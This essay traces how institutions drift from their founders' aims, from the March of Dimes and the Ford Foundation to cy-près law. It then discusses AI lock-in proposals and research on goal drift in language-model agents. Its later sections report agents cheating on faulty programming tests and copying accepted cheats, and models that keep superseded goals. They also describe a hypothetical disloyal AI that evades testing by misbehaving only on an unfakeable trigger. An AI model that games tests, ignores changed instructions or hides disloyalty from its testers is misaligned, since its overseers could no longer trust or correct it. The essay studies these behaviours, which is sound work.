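Some organisations achieve their purpose and then look for another. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. By 1951 its head, Basil O'Connor, could see that one of its grantees, Jonas Salk, might soon develop a vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how O'Connor hired an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about what would come next.

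Glasser commissioned a poll of 2,000 people and interviews with 234 leaders of local chapters. He then drew up 28 criteria for a new mission. One of the most important was that the disease threaten people of every class and region, because the foundation relied on small gifts from millions of donors. He and his colleagues recognised old age as a huge public health problem but rejected it, partly because they thought it would not interest the chapters. They chose arthritis and birth defects, and O'Connor announced the new programme in 1958, three years after the vaccine had proved effective.

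The foundation already had a way of raising money, and it looked for a problem that suited that method. The sociologist David Sills, who published a study of its volunteers in 1957, called replacing one aim with another a "succession of goals". He had expected the foundation to find a new aim because many volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against polio.

Many donors didn't stay with the foundation. Contributions had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and fell for ten years, and by 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent. The foundation stopped working on arthritis in 1964 and concentrated on birth defects, after which donations began to recover. It is now called the March of Dimes, and its own history describes further shifts, to healthy pregnancy in the 1970s and premature birth in the 2000s.

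Whether this was value drift depends on how broadly one describes the original goal. If the goal was to defeat polio, the foundation had nearly finished, but if it was to protect children from crippling diseases, O'Connor, who had led the organisation from the beginning, changed only the method. The foundation depended on yearly gifts, so supporters could refuse to fund a mission they didn't care about, whereas the trustees of a rich endowment can adopt a new mission without ever finding out what its founder's supporters would have thought.

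### Successors from a changed society

Even an organisation that resists all these pressures has to recruit new people, who grew up in a society whose values may have changed. Andover Theological Seminary in Massachusetts tried especially hard to guard against this. In 1805 Harvard, which Puritans had founded partly to train ministers, gave its chair of divinity to a Unitarian. Orthodox Congregationalists responded by founding Andover two years later. Its professors had to sign a detailed creed and renew their assent every five years. The founders declared that the creed must never change and set up a separate board of visitors to enforce it.

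By the 1880s, several professors had signed the creed but were teaching that people who died without hearing of Christ might get a chance to accept him after death. The visitors tried five of them for heresy and dismissed one, but the state's highest court set the dismissal aside in 1891. In 1908 the seminary moved to Cambridge and affiliated with Harvard. Over the century, the people who signed the unchanged creed had come to understand it differently.

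A simple model shows how quickly recruitment could dilute a founder's influence. Suppose a board replaces itself every ten years, and each new board takes 90 per cent of its aims from the old board and 10 per cent from the society around it. The founder's aims then make up 35 per cent of the board's aims after a century and 4 per cent after three. For them to make up half after 1,400 years, each new board could take only about 0.5 per cent of its aims from outside.

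### The Ford Foundation

American conservatives often cite the Ford Foundation as a warning of how far a foundation can depart from its donor's views. Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936 with $25,000. Bequests from him and his father made it the largest foundation in the world within about a decade. EBSCO's *Ford Foundation Is Established* describes how the foundation focused on local causes at first, and adds that the arrangement helped the family keep control of the Ford Motor Company.

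Edsel specified very little about how to use the money. According to the Ford Foundation's own history, the charter called for "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". The foundation's *Amended and Restated Articles of Incorporation* (2016) keep the same broad purpose and don't mention Detroit, free enterprise or hospitals. They give the foundation an unlimited term and let the trustees elect new trustees by majority vote, with no place reserved for the family.

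The largest change came from within the family. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, became president in 1943 and appointed a committee led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither to decide what to do with the new money. The committee recommended an international programme to reduce poverty and promote peace, democracy and education. The trustees approved this unanimously in 1949 and later recruited more members from outside the family. Henry Ford II resigned from the board in 1976. In his resignation letter, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that many professionals in philanthropy seemed to forget this.

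Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, argues that the Ford Foundation could not depart from its donor's intent because nobody had written that intent down. He quotes a 1973 interview in which Henry Ford II still praised the Gaither report but blamed himself for giving up control: "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board". Fleishman defends perpetual foundations, which may bias him, but the charter supports his argument.

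The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors foundations, replies that Fleishman leaves out a dispute over the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. Henry Ford II asked the foundation to help the hospital, but McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president, said that hospitals were not part of its programme. A trustee eventually persuaded Bundy to approve $100 million, but Bundy said this grant would be the last. The family had supported the hospital for decades and evidently expected the foundation to do so too, but this expectation was not in the charter and gave the family no power over the trustees.

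The Ford Foundation probably moved away from its donors' personal views. The elder Henry Ford wrote in 1922 that he had no patience with professional charity, and he would have disliked much of what the foundation later did. But it is a poor example of a broken promise, because he could have imposed conditions and did not.

Even Henry Ford II's letter was open to reinterpretation. He had asked the trustees to consider how the foundation could "strengthen and improve" the economic system that had produced it. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* describes how Darren Walker, a later president, quoted the letter in 2015 to support a new focus on inequality, arguing that reducing inequality would improve capitalism. The Ford family and the foundation have since reconciled. Ford and Walker recount in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement* that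 Henry Ford II's grandson joined the board in 2019.

After Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, John Olin, a conservative manufacturer, concluded that his own foundation would eventually be run by people who did not share his principles. He told his trustees to spend everything within their working lives, and the foundation made its last grants in 2005. This protected his purpose, but it gave up the long lifespan that an institution would need to gain outsized power in the way the argument describes.

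### Loose charters and strict ones

Successors who are free to adapt can also pursue something other than the founder's purpose. The Rockefeller Foundation's charter commits it "to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world", which rules out very little. But if a founder allows no discretion, successors may have to follow a purpose that no longer makes sense.

An institution can keep to its founder's purpose even after that purpose has become almost useless or harmful. Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St Louis, died in 1851 and left a third of his estate to help poor travellers passing through the city on their way to settle in the West. Within a few decades, there were hardly any such travellers left to help. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune for a boarding school for "poor white male orphans". The trustees followed this instruction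 for more than a century, and the school admitted its first Black pupils in 1968, after years of protests and lawsuits.

Some writers think a foundation's purpose should change over time. Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of Perpetuity, Part Two* points out that if the great American foundations had spent all their money long ago, some of it would have gone to causes now widely considered repugnant, such as eugenics. Perpetual foundations could instead change along with ideas about what is good for society. This is a reasonable argument for letting trustees use their judgement, but it gives a founder with unusual values no reason to expect those values to last.

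Founders can try to compromise by stating a broad goal, giving examples and appointing somebody to settle disputes. Andover gave this last role to a board of visitors, which could investigate the professors. But the board needed the courts to uphold its decisions, and its own members also had to be replaced over time.

### Cy-près

When a charitable purpose no longer works, courts can apply a doctrine called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Under the traditional American rule, a court first decides whether the purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable. If it has, and the donor had a general charitable aim beyond the exact instructions, the court directs the money to a purpose close to the original one. If the donor had no such aim, the gift fails and the property usually goes back to the donor's heirs.

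In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), Massachusetts's highest court applied the doctrine to the will of Francis Jackson, an abolitionist who died in 1861. Jackson had left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery and $2,000 to help fugitive slaves, but by the time the court ruled, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. Jackson would probably have approved of how the court redirected the money. It directed the larger sum to educating former slaves, and the smaller one to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

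The doctrine does not apply when the outdated condition was essential to the donor. Augustus Bacon, a senator from Georgia, left land to the city of Macon for a park that only white people could use. After the racial restriction became illegal, Georgia's courts decided that Bacon would rather have had no park than an integrated one, and the land went to his heirs. The US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1970.

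Courts have also refused to change a purpose merely because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil shares, then worth about $10 million, to benefit Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. Within a few years a takeover had raised their value to more than $250 million. The foundation in charge asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 the court ruled that the money had to stay in Marin.

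The rules have since become more flexible. A model law from 2000, which most American states have adopted, lets courts change a charitable purpose that has become wasteful and presumes that the donor had a general charitable aim. England's Charities Act of 1960 had already allowed changes to purposes that were no longer a suitable and effective use of the money.

Cy-près makes a strict charter less dangerous but its values somewhat less stable. Judges decide what counts as "near" by the ideas of their own time, and after several decisions the purpose may no longer be very near the original. The doctrine also does little to stop trustees from reinterpreting a purpose that can still be carried out. In most American states, the attorney general is the main person who can sue them, and a dead founder's friends often have no right to sue.

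### The apparent exceptions

Some institutions seem to have kept their purposes for many centuries. Whether they have depends on which of their aims one considers.

| Institution | What stayed much the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | The Nicene Creed, the sacraments, the aim of converting people | Teaching on interest, religious freedom and the death penalty; rule over central Italy |
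| University of Oxford | Teaching, awarding degrees, self-government | From training clergy to general education and research; admission of non-Anglicans and women |
| All Souls College, Oxford | A society of scholars | Prayers for the souls of the dead, a main purpose in 1438 |
| Kongo Gumi, Japan | Building temples; family control until 2006 | Offices, flats and investment in land |

The Church is the strongest case because its most important aims appear in texts that it still uses. But it has reversed itself on matters that once seemed serious. Pope Gregory XVI condemned liberty of conscience in 1832, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. Catholic theologians often describe such changes as developing a doctrine that was there all along. If they are right, the Church's final goals have lasted while its understanding of them improved.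 But Gregory would hardly have endorsed the result, so at least some of the Church's values have drifted if the test is what an earlier self would accept.

The Church has advantages that most institutions lack. It trains its own clergy for years, its leaders choose their successors from people who have spent decades inside it, and priests in its main branch have no legitimate children who might be given its property. In old Japanese family firms, a family with no suitable son can adopt a capable adult, often by marrying him to a daughter. But these firms usually aim to stay in business under the family's name, which is much easier to preserve than a plan for the world.

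Universities have lasted well. The American educator Clark Kerr counted about 85 Western institutions that existed by 1520 and still had recognisable forms and similar functions. About 70 of them were universities. But "similar functions" is a loose test. All Souls has survived for nearly six centuries, yet a founder who cared mainly about the prayers would not see it as a success.

These examples come from a much larger group, most of which has disappeared. Manichaeism, for instance, once had followers from the Roman Empire to China but has no surviving church. Suppose 10,000 institutions each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of ending and a separate 0.5 per cent chance per year of losing their purpose. After 500 years, about 820 would still exist, and about 67 of those would have kept their purpose. A list of those 67 would look impressive, even though more than 99 per cent of the founders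 had failed.

Selection can also make institutions look less faithful to their founders than they were. If institutions that adapt are more likely to survive, those that changed their aims will be overrepresented among the survivors. Some that kept to their founders' terms will be missing because they ran out of money or, like many monasteries and waqfs, lost their property to the state. The survivors are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a new institution would drift from its purpose.

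Surviving institutions can also seem to have kept their original purpose better than they did, because people tend to describe an old institution's purpose by whatever it still does. Oxford seems to have kept its purpose if that was learning, but not if it was to serve the Church, and its medieval members would probably not have separated the two.

### Cultural drift

Hanson remarks that firms, cities and nations are "roughly immortal" but often change their values. This fits most of these cases, and it fits cities best, since firms die quite often. Rome has been the capital of a pagan empire, a state ruled by popes and a secular republic. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson adds that software, which people can copy forever, also changes its effective values and "consistently rots".

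Since 2024 Hanson has extended this into a theory of cultural drift. The norms of any society keep changing, partly through fashion and activism, and many of the changes are harmful. In the past there were thousands of small societies, and those with harmful norms tended to shrink, lose wars or copy more successful neighbours. Over the past few centuries, these societies have merged into a few large cultures that are rich and mostly at peace. Hanson argues that selection among them is now weak, while their norms change faster than before. His main example of the harm is the fall in birth rates below the level needed to replace the population.

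Company cultures also decay, but there are many companies and bad ones soon fail, so newer firms with better habits replace them. This selection keeps business as a whole working even if no single firm preserves its culture. A perpetual institution that never failed would not be replaced in this way, so if its culture went wrong, it might stay wrong for as long as the money lasted.

The theory is hard to test. Contraception, education and housing costs may explain much of the fall in birth rates, and people disagree about which changes in values are harmful. The abolition of slavery was a rapid change in norms that few people would now call decay.

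Hanson thinks small, insular groups with many children might eventually replace the dominant culture. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000, doubling roughly every 20 years, and most of their children remain Amish. They limit the effect of a changing society by drawing almost all their members from their own families and running most of their own schools. But they have no central leadership and show little interest in ruling anyone else.

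### Do values set with age?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests that values are often easy to change early on and become rigid later, like molten glass as it cools. His example is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of intense philosophical debate in ancient China, after which the culture gradually became more rigid. He thinks the world is now in a similar period and that advanced AI could end it.

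Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill gives no measure of plasticity, so it is unclear how anyone could check whether the present is unusually plastic. MacAskill also mentions a single global culture, which suggests the opposite. Schliesser points out that historians call the time of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period. On this view, rival ideas flourished because no empire could suppress them, and institutions that prevent empires matter more than a culture's age.

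The institutions in this section also did not become steadily harder to change as they aged. The Ford Foundation took on a new programme 13 years after its founding, Andover's professors departed from their creed after about 80 years, and Oxford abolished most of its religious tests after roughly 700. China ended its Confucian examinations in 1905 and had a communist government by 1949. These are only a few cases, but they fit Schliesser's emphasis on outside conditions better than the image of cooling glass.

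Schliesser also criticises MacAskill's view of technology. Writing helped some ideas last for thousands of years, but it also let people record many more ideas, so a technology that preserves values need not make them uniform. He does not trust the economic models behind MacAskill's expectation that growth will slow, because small errors in them become large over centuries. One of the papers MacAskill relies on states that its results "are not a forecast".

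Finally, Schliesser disputes the claim that AI could let an institution pursue its agenda for millions of years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill cites for this claim, describes a scenario in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Schliesser considers it utopian to expect so much agreement among rival powers. His objection is weaker against an institution that one state imposes by force, because the other states would not have to agree to it.

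## Digital minds and institutions built to resist change

The institutions in the previous section drifted from their founders' purposes mainly because people ran them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove this cause, because software could do every job an institution needs. They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years. They claim only that people could build one with enough effort, and leave open whether anyone will want to.

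### Storing the founder's judgement

A charter doesn't cover questions that its author never considered. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors left too little detail about their views for anyone to know what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create. A stored mind could answer such questions. One way to make such a mind is whole-brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a person's brain closely enough to think as that person would. If Edsel Ford had left an emulation of himself, the Ford Foundation's trustees could have asked it about the hospital in Detroit.

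Another way is to train an AI system to understand the goal. It would discuss many unusual cases with the founders and keep extensive records about the founders, so that it could predict their opinions on later questions. Finnveden and colleagues expect this method to be available sooner than emulation and to give more control over the result. Emulated people would still have their ordinary self-interest, so each copy would want its own happiness, and the copies might end up in conflict.

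### Keeping the copies exact

A stored mind stays the same only if small errors don't build up. Computers store data as bits, each either 0 or 1, and cosmic rays or faulty hardware occasionally flip one. A simple protection is to keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value.

Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between resets. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which has a chance of about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the chance is about 1 in 100,000. If each copy flips independently with a small probability p, the chance of a wrong majority among 2k + 1 copies is roughly

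C(2k + 1, k + 1) × p^(k + 1)

The first term is the number of ways to choose the k + 1 copies that flip. With two more copies, one more has to flip, which multiplies the chance by p, while the number of ways to choose them grows less than fourfold. Each extra pair therefore multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by less than 4p, or 0.04 in this example. Adding copies reduces the chance of failure exponentially, while the storage needed grows in proportion to the number of copies.

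In an online discussion of the Forethought paper, Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden took a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed one reset a day. His assumptions give these results:

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong in a billion years | Expected errors in a petabyte |
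|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly every bit |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | About 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10^20 | 0.0001 |

Five copies would thus give a 99.99 per cent chance of keeping the whole petabyte intact. Voting can also protect calculations, with several machines performing each step and passing on the most common result. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

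Extra copies on one computer are no help if an earthquake destroys it, so the institution would also keep backups far apart. Finnveden imagines five sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its data on any day, and assumes the institution replaces a lost copy within a day. The chance of going a billion years without all five failing on the same day is about 99.96 per cent. Five copies at each of five sites take up 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether this would be a serious handicap against rivals, but Finnveden thinks an institution would need it only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

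Both calculations assume that failures are independent. If an event that destroys all five sites has a one in a million chance of happening each year, the data has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. Toby Ord estimates the same annual risk that a natural disaster will permanently end human civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI civilisation would be much hardier. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

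### Keeping the workers loyal

An institution that preserves its goal perfectly still needs somebody to act on it. The AI systems that do its daily work must share that goal, or at least want to obey whoever interprets it, and this must remain true as they learn.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system has the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution that already dominated the world would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do. It could use only systems about as capable as people, ban more powerful ones, and spend as long as it liked inspecting each design. They expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in power if nobody solves even this easier version.

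To prevent later drift, the institution could load the original mind from storage whenever a difficult question came up, explain the situation and ask for a decision. It could also load many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss their conclusions. If the verdict depended on the order, the institution would know that the briefing was affecting the judgement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

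Systems that do short tasks could be reset to a tested state after each one. Resetting is harder to use for research because a researcher needs to build up knowledge over a long time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies with much less exposure to the subject should have to approve every new design. Where drift is random, many copies with slightly different backgrounds could decide by majority vote.

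The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises and look for signs of disloyalty in their internal computations. A disloyal system might pass every simulation by misbehaving only in situations its testers could not fake. For example, it could wait until it saw the prime factors of a particular huge number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. The institution would then have to rely on supervision or on examining the system's internal computations.

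Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and surviving disruption "solid". They are less certain about making AI systems loyal and keeping them loyal. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't show that they have identified every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. They put the chance that a society could be stable for trillions of years at 20 per cent or more, and at more than 50 per cent if no aliens interfere.

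Accumulating wealth slowly requires much less than this. An agent with a yearly risk of drift of about 0.05 per cent would have an even chance of keeping its goals over the 1,400 years in the earlier example. That is a tenth of the rate Trammell tentatively suggested for past institutions, so even safeguards that are far from perfect could make a large difference.

### Uploaded rulers, designed successors and edited minds

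MacAskill's essay adds ways for people now alive, or their values, to stay in power. One is for a ruler to upload their mind and govern through copies, as Stalin does in the essay's example. Self-interest would weaken this arrangement, because every copy would remember ruling the Soviet Union, but most would have to take orders from another copy.

Rulers who did not want to live for ever could choose their successors' values instead. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose makers could choose the systems' preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A government whose citizens were created to approve of it would have little need to spy on them. With this ability, Andover Seminary's founders could have created professors who never wished to reinterpret the creed.

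MacAskill thinks designed successors could freeze a society's values even without a dictator. He cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones hold better theories. If moral progress works similarly, it could stop once each generation could give the next its own opinions.

People might also edit themselves. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent, and social pressure might lead many others to do the same. Some edits would be self-protecting. Someone who made themselves want to obey a certain teacher, and want to keep that desire, would have no motive to reverse the change. With this technology, Parfit's young Russian would not have needed his wife's promise, but he would also have been unable to abandon his ideals if they had been mistaken.

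### Would stability last once somebody achieved it?

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around randomly may eventually fall into the hole, where it stays until something knocks it out. Similarly, an agent whose goals drift may eventually find a way to stabilize them, and once it has truly done so, they will not start drifting again on their own.

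How much this matters depends on how likely stable values are to start drifting again. Suppose a civilisation with drifting values has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of making them stable. If a stable civilisation has a 0.001 per cent chance each year of starting to drift again, its values will be stable about 99 per cent of the time in the long run. If that chance is also 0.1 per cent, they will be stable only half the time.

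The argument also gives no reason to expect any particular values to last. Tomasik expects values to drift so much before anyone achieves stability that the ones that finally last may be almost completely alien to people today. An agent that wants to keep its present goals has to stabilise them early.

Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard. Human brains change slowly and resemble one another, which may be why nearly all cultures share some values, but anyone with access to a computer mind could alter its goals quickly and radically. Without strong protection, AI might therefore make values drift faster. An advanced AI might also be more like a society, with many interacting parts and no single goal that anyone could store.

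Self-improvement adds a further risk. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI system that modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct is practically guaranteed to go wrong. If each change had a one in a billion chance of corrupting its goals, the system would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping them intact through all the changes. At one in a million, the chance would be close to zero. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are possible for systems that learn as today's do. A restored original might not help much, because it would have to judge a successor far more intelligent than itself.

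### Old goals and new concepts

Preserving a goal exactly does not settle how it applies to situations an institution's founders never imagined. Suppose the founders told an AI system to preserve democracy, and people later learned to copy their own minds. With the same stored goal, the system could give every copy a vote, which would let a rich candidate win an election by making a million copies of themselves, or it could give copies no vote, which would exclude a million people from politics.

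A restored original could decide what to do, but it would first have to learn about copied minds, and doing so might change it. This would not be a problem if the system kept its values in a separate file that learning could not alter. In the online discussion, Finnveden agrees that such a system would not need most of the proposed safeguards against drift, which are meant for more humanlike minds.

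Hanson thinks it will be hard to keep values separate from the rest of a large system, because many parts of the system influence what it does. He allows that people might build competitive AIs whose values sit in a small, protected module. Such AIs would drift less, but he expects values across a population of them would still shift as some gained influence and others lost it.

Separate storage also doesn't protect against bad reasoning. The computer engineer Wei Dai imagines a civilisation that has permanently adopted the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce pleasure twice as efficiently. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share the flaw that makes it convincing, so none of them notices. They rebuild everything to the new design, which produces something other than pleasure.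 Finnveden replied that a civilisation could reduce this risk by repeating its reasoning under many conditions. He thinks competent civilisations would probably get things right in the end, but accepts that the question is open for any that keep thinking about philosophy.

### Does software rot?

Hanson remarks in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that software rots. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?*, he hypothesizes more broadly that systems that adapt to particular conditions tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. As programmers add features, more of a program comes to depend on its basic design, so the design gets harder to change until it is easier to start again. Hanson sees similar decay in brains, firms and legal systems.

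The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees, citing the Linux operating system. Linus Torvalds wrote its core for one type of personal computer, and after decades of updates it runs on phones and much of the internet. Lemire says it is now thousands of times more flexible. Hanson replies that such programs last because their basic design still suits the task, and that when a task needs a very different design, programmers usually have to start again.

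Hanson extended the argument to AI in an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, where he doubted predictions of an eternal mind that can preserve its values and improve itself without limit. As an exception, he noted that some generalist species have stayed adaptable over immense periods, even though every individual in them ages. He suspects that this required large evolutionary tradeoffs. He has also guessed that emulated people would become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that fresh scans of young humans would replace them. Finnveden and colleagues propose something similar, except that their fresh copies would all come from the same original.

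Rot in Hanson's sense is mainly a loss of adaptability, so it threatens an agent's competence more directly than its values. An exact copy of the first version of Linux has not decayed, but it would be useless on a modern phone. A mind restored after 1,000 years would have its old values but know almost nothing about the current world. The more the world had changed, the more the institution would have to teach the mind, and the more chances there would be for the teaching to alter its values.

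### Experiments on AI agents

Researchers have started to measure how well language models keep to a goal during long tasks, though no experiment can follow an AI system for centuries. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news and emails that pushed them towards a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score compared the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal under this pressure with the share it invested that way without pressure. Scores ranged from 0, meaning no drift, to a maximum of 1.

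When the instructions simply stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was to make a profit. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

Another version of the test is closer to the position of an agent that accumulates wealth for 1,000 years before using it. The models had to pursue profit for up to 64 simulated quarters so that they could cut emissions later, and then switch to doing so. In 240 runs, some over 90,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch. At worst, it was slightly slow to sell its old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit.

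Task length did not seem to be the main cause of the drift, since most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The models seem to have been continuing their earlier pattern of behaviour, though the evidence was only suggestive. A habit of saving might therefore outlast the reason for it, and an agent could become very rich without ever using its wealth for the original purpose.

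Newer models did better in a follow-up study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). Over 30 simulated quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly, and could see its past decisions, several carried on in the same way. In a harder version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

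Results were better when the models ranked patients in a simulated emergency room. Most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, so inherited drift depends a good deal on the setting. Where it happens, it is a problem for any institution whose workers learn from their predecessors' files.

Menon and colleagues also tried changing the official goal halfway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Both had also drifted in other tests, so they may have kept the old goal because of the same tendency to continue a pattern, rather than out of loyalty to it.

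Some drift starts from values that a model acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but were much less likely to abandon security or privacy. Violations also tended to increase over time, particularly under pressure. If a founder added an unusual goal to a model that already had strong values, the model might therefore lose the new goal first.

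Memory can also affect behaviour where it shouldn't. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, and set them tasks to which those preferences did not apply. The memories made the models' choices worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. An AI worker that worked for one employer for a long time could pick up many such habits. Wiping its memory would remove them, but it would also remove everything useful the AI had learned.

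These experiments test goals that researchers wrote into a prompt, using tasks that are very short compared with a human career. They are much better evidence about how drift can start than about how fast it would happen over centuries.

### When copies drift together

Majority voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this condition can easily fail. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that no correct program could pass it. Vaid instructed the agents to report such faults and forbade them to cheat, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the test expected.

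Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated if they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In most of the experiments, every agent was a copy of the same model, whose underlying network never changed, and the copies changed their behaviour together because they had read the same thing.

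Agents often copied cheats even when a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated as well. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. In networks where honest agents gave no warnings, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

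Suppose an institution has 101 copies of its original mind vote on each important decision. If each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a wrong majority is less than 1 in 10^22. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that all the copies have read the same misleading record, in which case each has a 94 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority will then be wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and adding a million copies would not lower that rate.

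Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting as a safeguard only against random drift, and Vaid's results give some support to their other safeguards. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so restarting removed most of the effect. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if nobody had marked the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it.

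The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An institution could reduce shared mistakes by using several different kinds of mind, but they might interpret the founder's goal differently. Exact copies preserve a goal better but share the same weaknesses.

Cheating on a programming test is also a much smaller change than adopting a new final goal. Vaid found no lasting change in the agents, and it is unknown whether accepted cheats could cause one if they entered a shared memory or later training.

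### The price of barring new ideas

An institution could try to keep its AI systems away from anything that might change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if an argument reliably unsettled these systems, the institution could build simpler systems to recognise and block it. A more cautious institution could halt all philosophy, and the most cautious could halt technological change as well. Its values might then survive even if they were incoherent, because nobody would examine them closely enough to notice.

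Wei Dai doubts that any filter could catch every argument that exploits an unknown flaw in the systems' reasoning. He also says that new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely, so it may be hard to stop philosophy without stopping technology. Finnveden replies that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative". It could give most AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything that resembled ethics, though he adds that this seems like a bad idea.

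Resisting change could make the future far less valuable. Dai argues that if the only workable way to fix a civilisation's values wasted 99 per cent of what its future could be worth, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility. Complete stagnation could also leave the institution stuck on Earth, where the ageing Sun is likely to end complex life within one or two billion years. Others who were free to keep inventing things could overtake it much sooner.

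## What fixed values cost in competition

An institution that protects its values by refusing to invent anything will probably fall behind its rivals. It is less clear whether stable values are a handicap for an agent that goes on inventing, trading and investing as well as anyone else. If they are a handicap, premise 2 works against premise 4, because whatever keeps the agent's goals the same also slows the growth of its share.

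### Can any goal survive competition?

On one view, competition determines which values last, because some values help the people who hold them gain resources. If one family loves work and another loves leisure, the first will probably get richer, and after many generations most wealth may belong to people who love work. Similarly, in the markets described earlier, wealth moves towards patient people with accurate beliefs.

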